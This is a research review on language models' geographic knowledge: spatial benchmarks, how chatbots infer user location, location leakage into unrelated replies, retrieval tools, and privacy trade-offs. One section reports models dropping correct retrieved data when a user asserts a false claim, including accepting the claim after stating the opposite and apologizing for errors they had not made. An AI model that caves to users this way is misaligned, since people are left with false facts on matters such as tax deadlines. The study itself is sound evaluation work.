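*GeoBenchmark* (Abayomi, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested only two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on relations between places instead of coordinates. Its 39,378 questions, such as "Is Dodworth east of Stockbridge?", cover direction, distance and topology for 809 wards, which are small electoral areas in English cities. Topology here means whether one area lies within another or borders it. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 33%.

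| Relation | Words used | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology | within, borders | 58–64% | 52–56% |
| Distance | near, close, far, distant | 48–54% | 38–49% |
| Direction | north, south, east, west | 34–38% | 33–36% |

The models did little better than guessing on directions. They also chose the first of the three options more than half the time, although it was right only a third of the time. Some questions may also have more than one correct answer, because Abayomi and colleagues describe one type of wrong option as another place with the same relation to the place in the question. If two wards both lie east of Stockbridge, for example, a model that picks the second one is marked wrong even though its answer is true.

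The study's abstract gives accuracy below 35% for questions that combine three relations, but the detailed results show 61% for Llama and 51% for Mistral in the multiple-choice format, higher than on questions with one relation. Extra relations may make a question easier, because the model can rule out an option if any one relation doesn't fit. The results are therefore weak evidence that models struggle to combine relations.

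### Leaving gaps in the map of a city

The tests above rarely show whether a correct answer comes from memory or from inference about the surrounding area. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training models on parts of a city and testing them on the rest.

One study used a language model to extract phrases about location, such as "Five-minute walk from the beach", from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. This gave 226,250 pairs of coordinates and descriptions for Los Angeles and 220,183 for London. The study then divided each city into a grid and withheld every listing in a random 20% of the cells. The cells measured about 555 by 527 meters in Los Angeles and 1.1 by 1.3 km in London.

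In the captioning task, a model receives a location and writes a description of it. Locations from the training data test memory, and locations in the withheld cells test what Chu and colleagues call spatial generalization. These cells are small, though. The middle of a single withheld cell in Los Angeles is only about 260 meters from its edge, so the test is more like describing a street between two familiar ones than describing an unknown town.

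The researchers fine-tuned three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B, and gave each one the location in five ways:

- the number of the grid cell
- a geohash, a short code in which nearby places often share their first characters
- the coordinates as text
- a continuous encoding
- the text and the continuous encoding together

Coordinates written as text are a poor guide to distance. The latitudes 33.999 and 34.001 have few digits in common but are about 200 meters apart, while 34.001 and 34.901 differ by one digit and are 100 km apart. The continuous encoding uses a fixed formula to turn a location into 144 numbers that change gradually as the location moves. A matrix learned in training then converts them to the format the model uses for words:

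Z = u(x)A

Here u(x) is the list of 144 numbers for location x, A is the matrix, and Z replaces a word in the prompt. The formula contains no information about either city, so the model has to learn about them from the listings.

### How well the models filled the gaps

Each model wrote four descriptions per location, and software compared them with the hosts' descriptions for similarity in meaning. Precision is the average similarity of the model's descriptions to their closest matches among the hosts', and recall is the reverse. The F1 score combines the two as in ListQA. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the three models.

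| Location given as | Los Angeles, trained | Los Angeles, gaps | London, trained | London, gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cell number | 53.9 | 49.1 | 55.9 | 51.8 |
| Geohash | 55.3 | 53.8 | 57.3 | 54.0 |
| Coordinates as text | 55.9 | 53.7 | 57.8 | 55.7 |
| Continuous encoding | 55.4 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| Text and continuous encoding | 55.5 | 54.6 | 57.6 | 56.1 |

Text coordinates worked best for locations in the training data, where they act as a unique label for each listing. The continuous encoding did better in gaps the training data didn't cover. Between trained locations and gaps, the average score fell by 2.2 points in Los Angeles and 2.1 in London with text coordinates, but by only 0.7 and 1.2 points with the continuous encoding.

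In the gaps, the continuous encoding has a small advantage over text, 1.0 point in Los Angeles and 0.4 in London. But a description picked at random from the training data already scores 44 in Los Angeles and 47 in London. Measured from those baselines, the continuous encoding improves on text by about 11% in Los Angeles and 5% in London. It scored higher than text for every model in both cities, but Chu and colleagues trained each captioning model only once, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

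Models could also fill a gap by repeating what hosts wrote nearby. For comparison, the researchers copied descriptions from the four nearest training locations. These copies scored 52.1 in the Los Angeles gaps and 53.1 in the London ones, and every encoding except the grid number beat them. The benefit of copying fell sharply once the nearest training location was more than about 200 meters away, while the models' scores fell more slowly. Part of the models' advantage may come from writing typical phrases, such as "close to restaurants", that match many listings, whereas a copied description may mention a particular café.

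Before fine-tuning, the models mostly scored about the same as random descriptions or worse. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models knew little about the two cities. The low scores could also reflect style, since a model that has never seen the short phrases in the data may describe the right neighborhood in very different words.

### From descriptions back to places

The grounding task goes in the opposite direction, from description to location. A separate model reads a description such as "close to Pasadena" and scores 10,000 cells covering the city by how well they fit. A prediction counts as a hit if the true location is among the top-scoring 1% of cells. Chu and colleagues trained this model with and without extra captions that the language models had written for locations in the gaps. If those captions contain real information about the locations, adding them should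 raise the hit rate.

Captions based on the continuous encoding raised the hit rate by 0.63 percentage points on average (p = 0.002). Those based on text coordinates raised it by 0.20 points, which could be chance, and those based on grid numbers lowered it by 2.68 points. The extra captions appear to use the same coordinates as the test listings, so they may help partly by showing where listings exist. The continuous encoding raised the hit rate by 0.43 points more than text did (p < 0.001), a fairer comparison because all the encodings share this advantage.

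Some individual improvements were much larger. For "close to Pasadena", the share of matching locations in the top 1% of cells rose from 0.7% to 18.2%, because the model chose the area around Pasadena instead of the middle of it. But across all such descriptions, the grid numbers were the only encoding that reliably changed this share, and they lowered it.

### Distances to an airport

Chu and colleagues also asked versions of Gemma 4 how far seven locations in the gaps were from Los Angeles International Airport. The table gives the answers in miles.

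| True distance | Before fine-tuning | Grid cell number | Coordinates as text | Continuous encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| 7.3 | 23.1 | 10.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| 9.6 | 15.1 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 14.0 | 18.1 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| 14.0 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| 18.0 | 18.1 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 21.3 | 15.1 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 24.0 |

Of these four, only the continuous encoding clearly separated the two nearest locations from the rest. Yet the grid version had the lowest average error, 4.7 miles against 5.6 for the continuous encoding, because it answered about 12 miles nearly every time and most of the true distances were not far from that. A model that barely responds to location can therefore still have a low average error. The fine-tuned models may also have overestimated distances because hosts usually give driving distances, while the researchers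 measured in a straight line.

### The map inside the fine-tuned models

The researchers also looked for a map in the models' activations by training a small neural network to predict a description's coordinates from them. Its errors were smaller for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. The continuous encoding did about as well as text or better, although the text versions had seen the coordinates written out during training. But this test used a random split of the training data, so descriptions from the same neighborhood could appear on both sides of the split, and the test therefore provides little evidence about the gaps.

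A second analysis grouped locations by the similarity of their activations, without using coordinates. With the continuous encoding, the groups formed more connected areas on the map, as expected from an input that changes gradually. One group also included the coasts around both Santa Monica and Long Beach, which are far apart. The encoding alone did not produce this group, so the model must have learned from the listings that the two areas are alike.

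### Why a map does not supply local rules

Chu and colleagues' models could fill gaps because nearby places often have similar descriptions. If hosts on both sides of a street mention the beach, a host on that street probably would too. But many of the facts behind location-blind answers can differ sharply between neighboring places. The legal drinking age is 21 in Detroit but 19 across the river in the Canadian city of Windsor, Ontario. A model that estimated Windsor's drinking age from Detroit's would get it wrong, however accurate its coordinates were.

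Local services are even harder to infer. A model can't work out a clinic's phone number from another clinic's, so it has to have read the number somewhere. But it can form a good estimate of a town's location by combining information from many kinds of text, including weather reports, travel directions and lists of neighboring towns, even if it has never seen a page about the town's parking rules.

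Specifying the place in a question does not fill gaps in a model's knowledge of that place. Every WorldBench prompt named the country, for example, but the models still got many of the country's statistics wrong. A model that has learned both a location and the rule that applies there may also fail to connect them.

To test this connection causally, researchers could ask a model for the drinking age in Windsor while shifting its activations along the directions that a probe associates with latitude and longitude, until the probe placed the city in Michigan. If the answer changed from 19 to 21, the model would be using its map to choose the rule. If only its answers about distance and direction changed, its knowledge of the rule would be separate from its map.

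## What happens when the model is told where the user is

Companies that run chatbots often know roughly where a user is. Telling the model can give a question that depends on location a single right answer, but it can also lead the model to mention the user's country where it is irrelevant, such as in a poem about time. A model told that the user is in Nigeria still needs facts about Nigeria, which it may have to look up.

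### How a location reaches the model

The most direct way to tell the model where the user is is for the user to say so. A developer can also put the location in the system prompt, a hidden instruction that the model reads before the conversation, or place a short user profile ahead of each message. Search tools often have their own location setting.

According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate a user's general area from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. If someone near San Francisco asks for good restaurants nearby, it may search for "top restaurants San Francisco". It may also use saved memories, such as a home city mentioned in an earlier conversation. Users can share their device's location too, but this is off by default. OpenAI warns that a VPN, which routes a connection through another place, can distort the estimate,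 and advises users who get results for the wrong area to name their city.

According to Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?*, Claude's consumer apps may use the IP address to find the user's city or region for features such as local search. Users can switch this off, but Anthropic still infers their country or region to prevent abuse and decide which features to offer. Google uses the device's general area, the IP address, and the home and work addresses in the user's Google account to make Gemini's answers more relevant, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

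Developers building apps on these models can supply the user's location themselves. The search tools from OpenAI and Anthropic accept an approximate location, given as a city, region, country and time zone. Google's Maps tool accepts a latitude and longitude, and lets Gemini use Google Maps when a question has geographical context.

It is less clear whether a model receives the user's location when it answers without searching. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes the location setting only as a way to localize search results. Claude searches for current or changing information but answers directly when a question concerns "established facts". An emergency number could easily count as one, in which case the setting might not affect the answer. OpenAI likewise describes ChatGPT as using approximate location for local results and does not say whether the location affects other answers.

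A model can also be given the wrong location when the developer sets none. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked GPT-5.5 which country the user was in, and it could not tell. When the developer enabled the search tool without setting a location, the model answered that the user was probably in the United States, even though it had not searched. OpenAI's server response also listed the tool's country as the US. Someone replied that this was expected behavior and advised developers to set the location themselves. The first developer objected that many apps don't have their users' locations, and found that sending a location setting with no country in it solved the problem.

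The default locale in that case came from the software around the model, so anyone who tests a model's default with a search tool on needs to check what locale information the software has already supplied.

### Location leakage

Location leakage means that a user's location appears in answers to questions that have nothing to do with place. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, measured it by comparing two rates:

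λ₀ = average of 1[f(x) mentions c]

λ_c = average of 1[f(x, c) mentions c]

Here x is a prompt unrelated to place, c is a country, and f is the model's reply. The first rate is how often the model mentions the country when its input includes no location, and the second is how often it does so when the input gives that country as the user's location. If the location has no effect, the two rates are equal.

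The researchers gave five models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", once for each of 193 countries. They stated the country in a profile block before the user's message, in a sentence in the system prompt, or in both. The table shows the share of replies that mentioned the country. GPT-5-nano's figure for both together comes from only 5,363 replies, rather than the full 19,300 for each model and method.

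| Model | Profile block | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

No model mentioned the country in more than 0.04% of replies when it wasn't given a location. After being given one, Qwen3-8B responded to the request for a metaphor by comparing time to a tide in Kiribati.

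The position of the country's name made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked about four times as often when the location was in a profile block as when it was in the system prompt. A model may treat a profile next to the request as part of the request. GPT-5-nano showed the opposite pattern, however, so developers would need to test each model. The system prompt also included the instruction to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged models to add local details.

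Software counted a reply as a leak if it contained the country's name or any word in that name longer than three letters. This method misses replies that name only a city, such as Bishkek for a user in Kyrgyzstan. It could also count the word "islands" as a leak for a user in the Solomon Islands, which may partly explain why Oceania has the highest average rates in all five models. Rates were near zero when the models were given no location, which suggests that accidental matches are rare overall.

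Not every leak is a fault. An Australian who asks for the plot of an action film may be happy with one set in Sydney. The study included no questions whose answers depend on place, so it can't show how much accuracy a model gains from knowing the user's location. Testing the same models, with the same profiles, on both LocQA's questions and this study's requests would measure both the gain in accuracy and the leakage.

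### Eight replies and a 793-fold increase

Col and Chan report a 793-fold increase in leakage for Llama 3.1-8B. They divided 31.72% by a baseline of 0.04%, or eight replies out of 19,300. Dividing the actual counts, 6,121 by 8, gives 765, and four more baseline leaks would have lowered the ratio to 510. The increase of almost 32 percentage points is a steadier measure, because a few replies hardly change it.

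The same table contains another error. It gives 1,714 leaks for the profile block and a rate of 22.29%, but 1,714 is 8.9% of 19,300 replies. Either the count is wrong or it comes from a smaller sample of about 7,700 replies. The counts and rates for the other two methods agree.

Col and Chan also replaced the country with the word "Unknown" to see whether the profile's format alone affects Llama's replies. The word appeared in 0.48% of replies with the profile block, 2.23% with the system prompt and 2.86% with both. Some replies treated it as a real place, as in "the kingdom of Unknown". The researchers conclude that the format alone raises leakage by up to 72 times.

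The baseline in that comparison counts country names, but the test counts the word "Unknown", which can also appear in ordinary phrases such as "for unknown reasons". A fair baseline would count the same word in replies written without a profile. The examples do show that some replies used the placeholder as a place name, so developers would do better to leave out an empty location field than to fill it with "Unknown".

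### Training a model to ignore the location

Col and Chan tried to remove leakage by fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They paired the same neutral reply with many different countries to teach the models to ignore the location. Llama's leakage rate went from 13.74% to 13.56% (p = 0.47) and Qwen's from 12.80% to 12.88% (p = 0.60). Chance could easily explain either change, although Col and Chan describe Qwen's as an increase in leakage.

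The researchers infer that the behavior is ingrained in pretraining and that light fine-tuning cannot remove it. One failed fine-tuning recipe is weak evidence for such a general claim. Such flat results could also mean that the training barely changed the models. The researchers didn't test the easier remedy of telling the model to use the location only when the answer depends on it.

Developers can also keep the location out of the prompt until the model needs it. For example, a model could call a tool that returns the device's location, so a request for a poem would normally involve no location. But the model then has to identify which questions depend on place, and models often fail to do this.

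### Looking up what the model lacks

Retrieval can supply a local fact that the model never learned, but it can fail in several ways.

The model's search may leave out the user's location. In the forum thread, another user asked GPT-5.5 in Japanese for the latest news without setting a location. By the model's own account, it searched in English for "latest news" and got mostly British, American, Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Nigerian sites, with no prominent Japanese ones. This is one informal trial, but it shows how an answer in Japanese can draw on pages written for readers in other countries. Even when the search named the place, the retrieval system in SituatedQA gave another place's answer about 6% of the time.

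Good local sources may also be scarce. OpenStreetMap, the free map that many spatial tools use, is more detailed in some regions than others. Nigeria's survey figures are public, but a search that returns short extracts from web pages may miss a table deep inside a PDF report.

Finally, the model may make poor use of what it finds. In LocalBench, web search improved one model's answers to narrative questions about American counties and made another's worse.

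### Street-level questions in one Indiana city

Retrieval works very well when a complete database and suitable tools are available. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has 82 questions about West Lafayette, Indiana, such as how far it is by bike from one building to another, or which five supermarkets are nearest to a school. The main results cover 70 of them. The marking is strict. For example, coordinates must be within 50 meters of the right point, and a route's length must usually be within 1% of the correct length.

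Without tools, models from several developers scored between 0.5% and 12.0%, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring highest. GPT-6 Luna scored 3.1%. With more time to reason, it reached only 4.3% and took more than four times as long, because a model cannot work out an address it never learned.

The researchers then connected the models to Limo, a set of 12 tools that find places, measure routes and search a map database. Scores across the same range of developers rose to between 92.2% and 100%. GPT-6 Luna reached 99.3%, and its answers took only 0.2 seconds longer on average but cost 2.2 times as much.

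GPT-6 Luna's score also depended on which tools it had. With two other toolsets, it scored 50.8% and 75.8%. The model got every route question wrong with one of them, which had no tool for routes. The services behind the tools may explain part of the difference, because Choudhary and colleagues computed the correct routes with the same routing software that Limo uses.

The gold answers also come from the same map data that the tools search. If the map lacks a pharmacy, both the gold answer and the model's reply will leave it out, and the reply will count as correct. The near-perfect scores therefore show that models can operate the tools, but not that the map is complete. The test covers a single American city, and the same tools could give much worse answers in a poorly mapped town. Maps also don't contain tax deadlines or drinking ages, so a developer would need a different database for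 those.

### Models that abandon the data in front of them

A model can read local data correctly and then disregard it when the user disagrees. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) tested this with 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Some ran both with and without step-by-step thinking, for a total of 16 configurations.

Software worked out the area that a person could reach on foot from one location in each of three cities. It then gave the model a summary of the area's population, buildings, streets, shops and services. The model had instructions to rely on the summary and not contradict it. The first two questions asked about the area, and the third included a false claim that the summary refuted. Rejecting the claim with evidence from the summary earned 1 point, and a hedged or unsupported correction earned half a point. Each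 configuration answered the questions ten times per city.

| Place | Evidence in the summary | False claim in the question | Share of possible points |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Side, Chicago | No supermarket among 119 places | Supermarkets are within an easy walk | 65% |
| Near the Marais, Paris | About 26,800 residents per km² | The area is calmer and less dense than the rest of the city | 43% |
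| Old Quarter, Hanoi | About 40,500 residents per km² | Hardly anyone lives there | 14% |

Llama 3.1 8B's first two answers about Chicago stated that the summary listed no supermarket, but its third answer accepted the user's supermarkets in eight of ten runs. Gemma 3 12B apologized in six of ten runs for an error it had not made.

The model's generation mattered more than its size. Gemma 4 12B scored about 23 of 30 points across the three cities, while Gemma 3 12B scored 4. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion weights, beat every Gemma 3 and Llama model. Models took 2.6 to 4.6 times as long to respond when they reasoned before answering, and the reasoning didn't consistently help.

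Perez attributes the Hanoi result partly to the Old Quarter's reputation as a place of shops and tourists. But the false claim came from the user, so the test can't separate the effect of a model's prior beliefs from the effect of its tendency to agree. Several models read the data correctly until the user contradicted it, which suggests that agreement mattered a lot. The summary also had a glossary with a note that resident counts can be very low in commercial districts, and models used this note to argue against the actual figure. Each city had only one false claim, so the differences between the cities may reflect how the claims were worded.

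These are small, compressed open models, and the strongest current models may be less susceptible. The same weakness could matter for a traveller who has the wrong rule in mind. If an American in Spain writes that they'll file their Spanish tax return by 15 April, a model that has just retrieved the Spanish deadline should correct them, but one with this weakness might not.

### Four ways to answer one question

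When a question names no place, a chatbot can assume a country, infer one from the available signals, ask the user, or make the answer conditional on the country. Suppose 100 people ask in English when the tax year ends. Fifty need the American date, 30 the British one and 20 the Australian one. Ten connect through a country other than the one whose tax rules they need. The model can give all three dates correctly.

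| Policy | Reply | Wrong answers | Effort for users | Location data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume | "31 December" | 50 | None | None |
| Infer | The date for the country of the connection | 10 | None | Country, from the IP address |
| Ask | "Which country's tax year do you mean?" | 0 | One more message each | Country, if the user chooses to give it |
| Conditional | All three dates, each with its country | 0 | Finding the right date | None |

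The zeros depend on the invented numbers. Asking users where they are works only if they reply and know which country's rules apply to them. A conditional answer can easily cover three countries, but one that covered nearly 200 would be useless. It fails users whose country is left out, though they can see that it is missing.

Inference also becomes safer if the reply names the country, as Wang and Suresh recommend. Let p be the share of users for whom the inferred country is right, E the cost of acting on a wrong answer, k the cost of answering a question, and m the share of wrongly placed users who overlook the country's name. The average cost per user is then:

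Ask: k

Infer silently: (1 − p) · E

Infer and name the country: (1 − p) · [(1 − m) · k + m · E]

Suppose the chatbot infers the right country 90% of the time (p), users overlook the country's name in an answer 10% of the time (m), and answering a question takes 15 seconds. If a wrong tax date wastes an hour, users lose an average of six minutes when the chatbot infers the country silently, 37 seconds when it names the country, and 15 seconds when it asks. If a wrong answer wastes only two minutes, they lose 12 seconds with silent inference, about 3 seconds with naming, and 15 seconds with asking. Asking is therefore best when a mistake would waste a lot of time and the user has time to reply, while naming the inferred country is better for minor questions. A trial with real users could measure how many overlook the country's name and how many give up when the chatbot asks a question.

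In an emergency, a delay can be as dangerous as a wrong phone number. The chatbot should immediately give the number for the most likely country, name that country, and ask the user in the same message to correct it if it's wrong.

### Travellers, migrants and privacy

Inferring a user's country fails most often when the user's language, internet connection and home don't all point to the same country. The right country also depends on the question, as with the Spanish tourist in Warsaw.

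| User | Language or wording | Connection | Country for an ambulance | Country for tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Briton on holiday in Australia | Britain or Australia | Australia | Australia | UK |
| A Pole who has settled in London and writes in Polish | Poland | UK | UK | Usually the UK |
| An American living in Madrid who uses a VPN server in New York | United States | United States | Spain | Spain and the United States |

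No single signal is right in every case. For a Briton abroad, the IP address gives the right ambulance number but the wrong tax year, while a saved home address would do the reverse. A saved address would also be wrong for a migrant who hasn't updated it. OpenAI notes that both the IP address and saved memories can affect ChatGPT's local results, but its help page gives no rule for when they conflict. Google estimates location from whichever of several sources are available and tells Search users how it arrived at the estimate.

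An American living in Madrid needs two answers to a tax question, one for Spain and one for the United States, which taxes its citizens abroad. A reply that explains how the answer depends on citizenship and residence handles this better than a guess at a single country.

Inferring a user's location intrudes most on their privacy because it uses information they did not type. ChatGPT may share a user's general location with outside search companies, though OpenAI says it does not pass on the IP address or account information. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read, along with related data such as location, for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. These practices may particularly worry someone with an uncertain immigration status or someone hiding from an abusive partner. Asking users where they are lets them choose whether to say, but their reply becomes part of the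 chat history.

A chatbot can reduce the drawbacks of using a user's location by using the least precise location it needs to answer the question. A country is enough for the emergency number, and a province is enough for the Canadian drinking age. Only questions such as where to find the nearest pharmacy need something close to an address.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

Each failure has a different remedy, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

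| Failure | Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't notice that the answer depends on place | Instructions or training to name the country an answer covers | The named country can still be wrong for the user |
| The model can't tell where the user is | A location from the device or connection, or a question to the user | Travellers may need more than one place |
| The model holds the local fact but uses another country's | The place stated in the prompt | Some errors remain even when the prompt names the place |
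| The model lacks the local fact | Retrieval, with the place in the search | Depends on good local sources |
| The search returns another country's pages | A correct location setting, or a list of approved websites | Someone has to maintain the list |
| The model abandons the data it retrieved | A model that resists false claims, or software that checks the reply | The software needs a known answer to check against |
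| The location leaks into unrelated replies | A location that the model receives only when it needs one | The model must recognize when that is |

Steering vectors can also correct the third failure, but they require access to the model's activations and can lower its accuracy on other questions.

Developers can already limit the search tools from OpenAI and Anthropic to a list of approved websites. The developer of a mental health app, for example, could restrict searches about crisis lines to official health services in the user's country.

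The company may not need the model to supply emergency numbers, because ordinary software can keep a checked list by country and insert the right number whenever a conversation suggests danger. The app still has to know which country the user is in, and someone has to update the list when a helpline closes.
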